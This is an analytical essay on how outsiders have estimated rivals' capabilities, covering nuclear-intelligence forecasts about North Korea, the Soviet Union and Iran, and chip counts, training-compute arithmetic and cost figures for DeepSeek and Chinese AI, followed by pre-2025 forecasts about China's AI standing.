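Hymans also cited the staff's training. During the Cold War, North Korea sent about 250 specialists to the nuclear research institute at Dubna, in the Soviet Union. Only about 25 of them defended a thesis of any kind, and only two earned doctorates. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a Soviet doctorate ranked above the degree roughly equivalent to a Western PhD, and specialists could learn useful practical skills without either. The figures also provide little information about the people North Korea had trained at home since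 then.

The country's main nuclear complex, Yongbyon, stood on a flood plain. River water seeped into the basements, and after the floods of 1995 and 1996 the complex lost its main power supply for several months. The emergency generators also failed, and some reactor equipment froze in winter. This was bad planning, but the builders had chosen the site decades earlier, and the reactor there had still produced the plutonium that everyone was counting.

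Hymans qualified his claims. He wrote that nobody outside North Korea could be certain how its program worked, that Mao's China had shown neopatrimonial rule was not always fatal, and that North Korea might recover from its failed test. He wanted to stop analysts from treating the worst case as established fact. But he did not expect a recovery, because he thought such regimes were bad at learning from mistakes, and he cited the country's half-century of economic failure as evidence. Among the assumptions he listed as most likely to be wrong, the only one about technical capacity was that the program was still functioning at all.

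### North Korea: the later tests

North Korea tested again in 2009, in 2013, twice in 2016 and once in 2017. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from the shock it sends through the ground, and their estimates depend on the depth and type of rock they assume. By rough estimates, the 2009 test yielded a few kilotons, the 2013 and January 2016 tests around 10, and the September 2016 test between 10 and 25. Most estimates for the September 2017 test exceed 100 kilotons, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. North Korea also carried out 23 flight tests of ballistic missiles in 2017, including three of intercontinental missiles, according to the Lowy Institute's *Trump, Kim and the North Korean nuclear missile melodrama*.

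Experts disagreed about the second test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote that it "erased lingering doubts" about North Korea's ability to build a bomb (Hecker (2012), in *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises*). In the same year, Hymans wrote that this test, too, had not worked properly. Later tests confirmed that North Korea could build a bomb, as Hecker had concluded.

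*North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) compares the outcome with the main academic theories of why states acquire nuclear weapons. Most had given North Korea little chance because it was poor, neopatrimonial and under threat of attack, and the article recommends that scholars reconsider the role of regime type, among other factors. It also reports that by the end of the 1970s North Korea had chosen a reactor design that used natural uranium and needed no heavy water, so that it would depend as little as possible on foreign suppliers. That choice fits poorly with Hymans's picture of erratic technical decisions. The reactor was running by the mid-1980s and was still in use two decades later.

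Hymans had offered a partial defense in 2013, four years before the largest test. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* he wrote that neopatrimonial states could build the bomb but would usually take much longer and fail more often than most analysts expected. North Korea did take more than 25 years to get from the reactor decision to its first test. But a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight of those years, so poor management cannot explain all of the delay.

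Hymans's theory describes what usually happens, so it can survive one exception. The more specific error in his 2008 assessment was to infer from the state of the economy that the weapons program would not learn from its mistakes. His own *Botching the Bomb* contains a warning against this inference, in a quotation from the historian David Holloway about Stalin's physicists, who kept much of their autonomy in a police state that managed most other things badly. Hymans doubted that North Korea's rulers would allow their scientists similar autonomy, but he had almost no direct evidence of how the regime treated them.

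Estimates based on counting plutonium were mostly better on North Korea. In the 1990s, American agencies believed that the country already had one or two bombs, but the weak test in 2006 suggests that those bombs, if they existed, would not have worked properly. Hymans has a better record on Iran. Most official American and Israeli estimates of the 1990s predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, and officials later moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Hymans called these forecasts unconvincing in 2012, and 2015 also passed without a bomb, though Iran's leaders may have chosen to stop short of one.

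### Groves and the industrialists

More than sixty years before Hymans wrote about North Korea, General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime American bomb project, also judged a rival's organization and underestimated it by a much wider margin. He predicted that the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. Groves had experience in nuclear intelligence. Jackson notes in *Book Review Roundtable* that he had also run the intelligence effort against Germany's nuclear program, an effort the historian Vince Houghton considers a great success.

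Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, uses archival records to show how Groves reached the figure. In May 1945 Groves telephoned G. W. Read, a senior official at DuPont, the chemical company that had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Read said the mechanics at an ammonia plant DuPont had once built in Moscow were so poor that they "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". He did not think the Soviets would live long enough to build a plant like Hanford, even with American blueprints.

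On 1 June Groves heard similar views at a meeting of the Interim Committee, which was advising the government on nuclear policy. Four industrialists estimated how long the Soviets would need to copy the plants their companies had worked on:

| Industrialist | Type of plant | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Walter Carpenter, DuPont | plutonium production | at least 4 or 5 years, given the basic plans |
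| George Bucher, Westinghouse | electromagnetic enrichment | at least 3 years, with German help |
| James Rafferty, Union Carbide | enrichment through porous barriers | at least 10 years, without American knowledge |
| James White, Tennessee Eastman | electromagnetic enrichment | no figure, but doubted the Soviets could make precise enough equipment |

None of these estimates comes close to 20 years. Carpenter's was the most relevant because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. It was also nearly right, since the Soviets tested that bomb four years and three months after the meeting. Groves seems to have paid more attention to the industrialists' scorn for Soviet labor than to their numbers. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them its complete blueprints on the day Japan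 surrendered.

The claim about blueprints relied on the importance of tacit knowledge, which Groves understood better than almost anyone. But he did not allow for how quickly the Soviets could train skilled workers for a project that had priority over others for the country's scientists. The mechanics at a Moscow ammonia plant were not representative of the people Stalin would assign to the bomb.

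Houghton calls the error mirror-imaging, which means assuming a rival will do something the way one's own side did. Groves pointed out that the blueprints for most of the Oak Ridge enrichment works would cover about 500 acres. But the Americans had built several kinds of plant at once because they didn't know which would work. The Soviets needed only one that worked, and spies had told them a good deal about the American choices.

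Groves's date was so late because he took the American project as his model and then assumed that the people copying it were far less able. Mirror-imaging alone would have given an earlier date. The analysts who calculated in 1947 how soon the Soviets could have a bomb if they worked at American speed came within months of the right answer. Contempt for the Soviets was common in Washington. President Truman thought they would never build a bomb, and in 1949 he wondered aloud how "those Asiatics" had managed it.

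### How often nuclear intelligence has been right

Histories of famous mistakes cannot show how often analysts are wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, illustrates this problem with the example of a general who estimates a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses it. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large set of such predictions can show which is more likely.

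Three research projects have assembled sets of nuclear estimates. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American intelligence on sixteen national programs for *Misunderestimation* (2006). Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War, and summarized the results for Good Authority, a political science website, in 2018. Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored American predictions about which countries would seek nuclear weapons. Their results look hard to reconcile:

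| Study | What it judged | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and Mount | progress of 16 programs | 1940s to 1990s | nine programs overestimated |
| Bollfrass | individual estimates of nuclear programs | Cold War | over 90 percent of US and British estimates correct; underestimates ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s |
| Miller | 199 US assessments of intentions | 1957 to 1966 | close to 80 percent correct |

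The count of nine comes from Montgomery's later account, which Koch reports in the 2010 article *Weapons grade*. Libya, North Korea and Iran were among the nine. Montgomery and Mount mainly blame policy. When relations with a country worsened, estimates of its program tended to become more alarming.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as one case. Suppose an agency correctly reports every year for nineteen years that a country has no bomb, then fails to notice in the twentieth year that the country has built one. The agency's annual reports were right 95 percent of the time. A researcher who gives each country a single verdict may still reasonably record a failure, since the twentieth report mattered most. The high success rate Bollfrass found and the long list of errors Montgomery and Mount compiled could therefore both accurately describe American intelligence.

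The studies also cover different periods. Bollfrass's data end with the Cold War, so they leave out the exaggerated estimates of Libya in 2001 and Iraq in 2002. He describes Iraq as a major exception to the usual pattern of underestimation. Montgomery and Mount include Iraq in the 1990s and several other programs that made little progress after years of American warnings. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) also finds that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War were too pessimistic, but many of these were about how widely nuclear weapons would spread. Forecasters who start from the number of countries able to build a bomb will usually predict too many nuclear states, because most of those countries never try.

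Miller's study concerns that choice and offers little evidence about engineering skill. West Germany and Japan, both American allies, were the countries most often assessed, and North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya do not appear. An assessment counted as correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the stated time, or gave it less than even odds and it did not. The overall rate also combines years of very different accuracy. According to the online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, analysts were right 39 percent of the time in 1957 and 92 percent in 1960. Miller credits them with learning from their early mistakes. In a 1964 estimate, analysts still predicted India's bomb but not Israel's, according to the title of the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*.

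The appendix's figures imply that a forecaster who always predicted that a country would not seek the bomb would have been right about 63 percent of the time. The analysts did worse than this baseline in 1957 and 1958, when they were right 49 percent of the time and the baseline would have been right 58 percent. They did much better from 1960 to 1966, with 87 percent against the baseline's 64.

Coding decisions change the results too. Miller's overall rate falls to 75 percent with another scholar's list of which countries had sought nuclear weapons. Miller also left out 54 assessments because words such as "could" and "might" made them impossible to score. The estimate that Libya could have a bomb by 2007 would probably have been left out for the same reason.

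New evidence can change whether an estimate looks correct after a study has judged it. In 2010 Montgomery thought American warnings about a North Korean uranium enrichment program were dubious, but later that year North Korea unveiled an enrichment plant. The assessment also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Bollfrass points out that American agencies failed to predict particular North Korean tests but correctly warned, decades ahead, roughly when the country would be able to threaten the American mainland.

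None of the three studies compares estimates based on materials with estimates based on a judgment of the organization, so their success rates don't show which method works better. Bollfrass found that agencies assessed large, complex programs less accurately than small ones, and that collecting more information about them did not seem to make up the difference. Agencies were also less accurate about programs that relied heavily on imports, which surprised him, because foreign purchases should be easier to track. One possible explanation is that states sometimes buy equipment they don't put to use, as Libya did with the crates it left unopened.

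## Counting a laboratory's chips and converting them into training compute

In January 2025, outsiders' estimates of DeepSeek's hardware ranged from the equivalent of about 6,000 H100 chips to 50,000. The outsiders disagreed about how many chips the company had, and some counted weak chips as strong ones. Even a correct count would not have shown how much training compute the chips could deliver or how good a model DeepSeek could make with it.

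### Counting a country's chips

Most counts start with sales. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but doesn't list how many of each chip it sold. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip models, mostly using the company's comments on its earnings, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. It can check the total against Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Bookkeeping errors can also distort a count. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

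ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 estimate, adds up the computing power that Chinese organizations get through four channels. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

| Channel | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
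| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Estimates of legal purchases have the narrowest range because Nvidia designed most of the chips it could legally sell in China only for that market, so its sales of those models equal China's purchases. The main exception is the A100, an older chip that Nvidia sold worldwide. Analysts have to guess what share of A100s went to China before the October 2022 export controls.

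Chinese chipmakers' own reports give a fair idea of how many chips they ship, but much less idea of how well the chips work. ChinaTalk equates the computing power of Huawei's 650,000 Ascend 910C chips to that of about 499,000 Nvidia H100s, based on published specifications. Production forecasts vary more. An analysis from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a range for Huawei's 2026 output equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, which are much more powerful than H100s.

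Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips by combining two calculations. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which point to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025, and scales this up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one handles. Their medians are 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, and for the same known cases, the total at 10 percent is eight times the total at 80 percent. A single new case can also change an estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors charged Supermicro employees over the diversion of about $2.5 billion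 worth of servers.

Analysts can also mistake a count of chips for a count of H100-equivalents. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk included these in its total as 140,000 H100-equivalents. But the think tank had assumed that about a third of the chips were A100s, which do less than a third of an H100's arithmetic. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

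Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap fits other evidence of smuggling through Malaysia. But two countries can classify the same shipment differently, and a server's value doesn't show which chips it contains.

Rented chips are even harder to count because they never enter China. ChinaTalk added up known data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power goes to Chinese firms, but none would answer. ChinaTalk doubts that laboratories can use these distant chips for large training runs. That doubt seems too cautious, since Chinese companies have been renting chips in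 Southeast Asia for training.

Power connections and satellite photographs work best for very large sites. A power connection limits how many chips a site can run, but it can't show how many are installed, which model they are, or whether they are running. Such a search could easily have missed DeepSeek, because the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have drawn only about 2 megawatts.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen the first estimate, estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models and also reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

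### DeepSeek's chips

National totals don't show which laboratory has the chips. To find out, outsiders rely on company statements, leaks and estimates of spending.

The best-documented part of DeepSeek's hardware is the oldest. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023), published well before DeepSeek was famous, reports that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, spent 1 billion yuan on a supercomputer with about 10,000 A100s. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the purchase to 2021, before any American restrictions. ChinaTalk's figures imply that an A100 is equivalent to about 0.315 H100s, so the 10,000 chips come to roughly 3,150 H100-equivalents.

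DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia made the H800 for China with the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but slower connections between chips, and could legally sell it there until October 2023. DeepSeek may have had other chips outside this cluster.

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, shared with High-Flyer and spread over several locations. These included about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. They gave no figure for the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip, but it was the only one Nvidia could still sell in China, so a reasonable assumption is that H20s made up the other 30,000. ChinaTalk's figures put an H20 at about 0.15 of an H100. The conversion is then:

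10,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100-equivalents

This is about half the headline number. The conversion measures arithmetic, which matters most for training. H20s have a lot of fast memory and are arguably better than H100s for serving users, so the conversion understates DeepSeek's capacity to serve its customers.

Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, made a much stronger claim in January 2025, when he told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The claim spread quickly and sometimes inaccurately. TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* at one point credits it to DeepSeek's chief executive. Wang may have heard a version of the SemiAnalysis estimate in which "Hopper" had been changed to "H100". Patel and colleagues warned that the two were not the same.

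Chinese AI specialists in a private discussion thought both versions were too high. According to Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, they believed the company had around 10,000 A100s, possibly 3,000 H800s, and no chips that broke the export rules.

| Count | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's purchase of 2021 | 10,000 A100s | about 3,150 |
| Cluster that trained V3 | 2,048 H800s | 2,048 |
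| Chinese discussion | 10,000 A100s and 3,000 H800s | about 6,150 |
| Patel and colleagues | 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and an assumed 30,000 H20s | about 24,500 |
| Wang | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |

The national totals make Wang's number look unlikely. Nvidia could not legally sell H100s in China, so DeepSeek would have had to rent them abroad or buy them from smugglers. If it had bought them all from smugglers, it would have held more than a third of the 140,000 chips that the Center for a New American Security estimated were smuggled in during 2024. The 10,000 H800s in the SemiAnalysis estimate are easier to believe, because they would be about 9 percent of the 116,000 that Chinese customers bought in the year the chip was legal.

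Estimates of spending can't settle how much computing power a laboratory has. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had invested more than $500 million in chips. At the H100's launch price of about $34,000, $500 million buys nearly 15,000 of them. Judging by its total purchases, China paid about $12,000 for each H20. At that price, the same sum buys about 42,000 H20s, with the combined computing power of only 6,200 H100s.

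Later evidence is mixed. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News. In July 2026, leaked minutes of an investor meeting put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 "H-series" equivalents, most of it delivered in the previous two months, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 until the spring of 2026, and the SemiAnalysis figure for January 2025 was far too high. But Bloomberg had not verified the minutes when Fortune (2026) carried its story about them, and Liang had a reason to stress the shortage because he was raising money. He also says in the minutes that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", according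 to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That conflicts with the Chinese specialists' confidence that it never did.

These counts also go out of date quickly. By September 2026 DeepSeek was planning a data center in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

### From chips to training compute

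Outsiders can calculate a model's training compute in two ways. One starts with the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak rate × utilization

The peak rate is the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second, and utilization is the share of it that the training run achieves. The other starts with the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. For each token, training takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to produce a prediction, and about four more operations to calculate how the parameter should change, for a total of about six.

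V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours in total for V3, but the hardware formula uses only the 2.664 million from pretraining, the main stage, because the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only that stage. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours training V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 on the final adjustments known as post-training. The pretraining hours come to about 9.6 billion chip-seconds.

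In a January 2025 analysis, Epoch AI took the H800's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic as 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips running at that rate without pause would have done 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so utilization was 23 percent of that maximum.

Actual utilization is probably lower, because Epoch AI assumed the version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. DeepSeek describes machines that join eight chips through NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast internal connections. Machines of that kind use a faster version with a peak of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which reduces the utilization estimate to 17 percent. Using all 2.788 million hours instead of the pretraining hours would lower either estimate by about one percentage point.

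These percentages understate the skill of DeepSeek's engineers. Some of V3's training calculations used 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak rate is half as high, and the factor of six omits part of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Measured against the 16-bit peak, the run's utilization would be about 35 percent. An outsider who wrongly assumed 16-bit training at 35 percent would therefore have got the right total.

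Outsiders can verify only some of the inputs. Because DeepSeek published V3's weights, anyone can check the model's size, and Epoch AI confirmed from the configuration file that nearly all of its 671 billion parameters are where DeepSeek says they are. The token count and chip-hours come only from DeepSeek, though they are at least consistent with each other. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, or about 180,000 chip-hours. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to the 2.664 million chip-hours it reports. Epoch AI saw no sign of underreporting. If anything, it found that the run used surprisingly many chip-hours for a model of this design.

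Training V3 took the equivalent of about 318 H800s running for a year. The lowest estimate, 6,150 H100-equivalents, would be enough for nearly 20 such runs a year, or somewhat fewer because it includes A100s, which lack the 8-bit format V3 used. The SemiAnalysis estimate would be enough for 77, and Wang's for 157. So DeepSeek had enough chips to train V3 even on the lowest count. The dispute matters more for judging how many experiments it could run and how many users it could serve.

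### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, a number that became famous in January 2025. It is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At $3 an hour the same run would have cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the figure is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, not a record of what the company paid.

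DeepSeek states in the same report that the sum excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. The sum also leaves out salaries, data collection and cleaning, and the purchase of the cluster. At the H100's launch price, 2,048 chips would have cost about $70 million without servers. The sum almost certainly omits the cost of training the earlier R1-series reasoning model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 during post-training, since the 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training would hardly have been enough to train it.

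Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times the famous figure. The two numbers are compatible because the larger is the price of a fleet that its owners use for years and for many purposes, while the smaller is the rental value of some of those chips for about two months.

DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers to a problem and is adjusted to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The cost of this further training became public in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts it at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3.

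This figure, too, is mostly chip-hours times a price. Reuters reported that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* reports that DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, for about 198 hours. It gives the number of chips as 648, probably because the multiplication sign was dropped from "64 × 8", which is 512. Two runs on 512 chips come to about 142,000 chip-hours, or $285,000 at $2 an hour, which leaves about $9,000 for other steps. With 648 chips, the two runs alone would have cost $360,000, more than the published total.

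The $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3, the model DeepSeek started from. It also excludes salaries and failed experiments, and apparently the preparatory work DeepSeek did on A100s with a smaller model.

Two forecasts of the R1 figure had been too high. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million from details in the original paper, but warned that it had guessed how many answers the model produced at each step. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal more chips than its public story suggested. The published runs needed only a quarter of the V3 cluster, though this is weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek owned.

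### Where skill enters the arithmetic

DeepSeek's engineers affected almost every term in the two formulas. They reduced the number of active parameters by building V3 as a mixture of experts. Most of such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In each of V3's 58 expert layers, a token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one more that every token uses, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token. A model that used all 671 billion for every token would need 18 times as much training compute, though it would probably be somewhat better.

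The router tends to favor a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually correct this by penalizing uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's score. The training program lowers the bias slightly when an expert receives too many tokens and raises it when the expert receives too few. The bias affects only where tokens go, so it interferes less with what the model learns.

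Low-precision training raises the peak rate. Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but 8-bit numbers are so coarse that one extreme value can make all the others sharing its scale inaccurate. DeepSeek's engineers therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, using groups of 128 in some parts of the calculation. They also found that the H800 kept too few digits when it summed many 8-bit products. In one test this caused errors of nearly 2 percent, so they moved the running totals into more precise arithmetic at regular intervals. DeepSeek presented V3 as the first proof that this kind of training works at very large scale. Patel and colleagues write that leading American laboratories had been doing it for some time. Both claims could be true if those laboratories had not published their results.

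Utilization depended on how quickly data moved between chips. The experts sat on different chips, so tokens had to travel between them, and Nvidia had weakened the H800's connections to satisfy the export rules. Epoch AI calculated that sending every token to its experts once would have taken 11 days if all the traffic had gone over the network between machines. With the return trips and the learning step, communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run did. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that lets the chips calculate on one batch while they send and receive another.

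Another of DeepSeek's methods hardly shows up in training compute. While a model writes an answer, it stores data about the text so far, which can fill a chip's memory in long conversations. V3 compresses this data using a method called multi-head latent attention. Patel and colleagues put the memory saving at about 93 percent compared with the standard method. In exchange, the chip has to do more arithmetic. A laboratory that uses this method can serve more people with the same chips, which an estimate based on arithmetic rates would miss.

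Neither formula measures how good the finished model is, which also depends on algorithmic efficiency, the capability a method yields per unit of training compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and performed much worse, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to V3's better design. But methods were improving everywhere, and Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o seven months after its release, and at that rate the compute needed would have fallen to about 45 percent of its original level by then. Observers should therefore have expected some of V3's efficiency from any good laboratory at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's methods were still about six months behind those of the leading American laboratories.

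Finding such methods also takes chips. Patel and colleagues report that the compressed memory took a team several months and many chip-hours to develop. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. The larger was about the size of its previous model, V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. By the second formula, training the larger model once in each format to test this one successful method would take about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 percent of V3's pretraining compute.

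## What analysts said about Chinese AI before 2025

Whether chip counts misled observers depends on what they said before 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. From 2017 to 2021, prominent Americans expected China to catch up with the United States or overtake it, and they pointed to its plans, talent and published research. After the export controls of October 2022, observers usually thought China was years behind, though a shortage of chips was only one of the reasons they gave. A few readers of DeepSeek's technical papers rated the company highly in 2024, well before investors noticed it.

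### Early forecasts that China would catch up

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up in AI by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He was summarizing a plan the Chinese government had just published, according to the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), but Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the timeline as his own prediction. When an audience member asked for a forecast, Schmidt said he assumed the American lead would last another five years, and that the two countries might then be at about the same level.

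His reasons were mostly about talent. Chinese programmers kept winning top places in coding contests, he said, and the country's leading computer scientists had gone to Wuzhen that spring to watch Google's AlphaGo program beat the world's best Go player. He may well have been right about the talent, but he expected the result too early. Exactly five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Fortune (2024) calls the United States the clear front-runner from that month on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, did not judge that China had "largely caught up" until June 2026.

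Other forecasters counted research papers. Cady and Etzioni's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (March 2019) analyzed more than two million academic AI papers. China already published more than the United States. Extending the trends, Cady and Etzioni forecast that China would also lead in the most-cited 50 percent of papers in 2019, the most-cited 10 percent in 2020 and the most-cited 1 percent by 2025. China's share of authorship in the most-cited 10 percent had reached 26.5 percent in 2018, compared with 29 percent for the United States, according to Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*.

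This was a good forecast about papers, if anything a little cautious. *The Sino-American tech race*, an article published after ChatGPT's release, dates China's lead in highly cited AI papers to 2019. But a reader who used papers to measure AI capacity would have been badly surprised in 2022, when the most important new product came from an American company. Citation totals cover a whole academic field, but the leading language models were built by a few company laboratories with very large computing budgets.

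The American government's main public assessment came in March 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. The report's opening letter calls China "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications. The *Final Report Executive Summary* adds that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States within ten years if trends did not change. That condition makes the forecast hard to judge, and the ten years run until 2031. The description of China as a peer fits 2026 better than 2021.

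Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist then at Oxford who translated Chinese writing on AI, disagreed. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported that he thought people exaggerated China's abilities. He seemed to be right for the next few years.

### Wu Dao 2.0

In the summer of 2021 the Beijing Academy of AI, a state laboratory, released Wu Dao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. *Forbes* called it an example of "bigger, stronger, faster AI". Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) later explained in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, why the parameter count had misled people.

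A model with more parameters is bigger but not necessarily better, especially if its developers don't also increase the data and computing power they use to train it. The comparison with GPT-3 was also unfair, because GPT-3 was a single model while Wu Dao 2.0 combined the predictions of several. Parameter counts can also be a poor guide to training compute: DeepSeek's V3 has nearly ten times as many total parameters as Meta's Llama 3 70B but took only about half as much compute to train, because it uses a small share of them for each token. Toner, Xiao and Ding add that the academy's researchers had phrased some test questions in ways that made Wu Dao 2.0 look stronger than it was.

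Analysts could have found better evidence about the academy by looking at how it worked. In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford published a long paper on the future of large AI models. Seven months later, the academy released a similarly long review with almost as many authors, and within weeks a Google researcher found that large sections of it were plagiarized from foreign papers. Chinese-language media speculated that the graduate students who drafted it had faced extreme pressure to meet short deadlines. In 2024, according to GZERO Media's *China worries about falling behind on AI*, researchers at the same academy reportedly warned Premier Li Qiang that China was far behind and depended on foreign open models such as Meta's LLaMA.

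### Low estimates after the export controls

In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that fear of China should not stop Congress from regulating AI. They wrote that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months", and that Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years.

They argued, in part, that most of China's AI industry relied on hardware that Washington could restrict. They had found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. But they noted that Chinese laboratories could legally rent the best American chips from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. They didn't estimate how many chips any laboratory had.

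Most of the article concerns other weaknesses. Chinese teams mainly reproduced and adjusted foreign research. Baidu, the search company, had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples, and users then found that it made mistakes in basic math. Censorship forced developers to restrict what their models could discuss, which made the models less useful. A draft regulation would have required companies to verify the accuracy of their training data, a huge task for models trained on text from the web. A weak economy was also pushing Chinese startups to move abroad.

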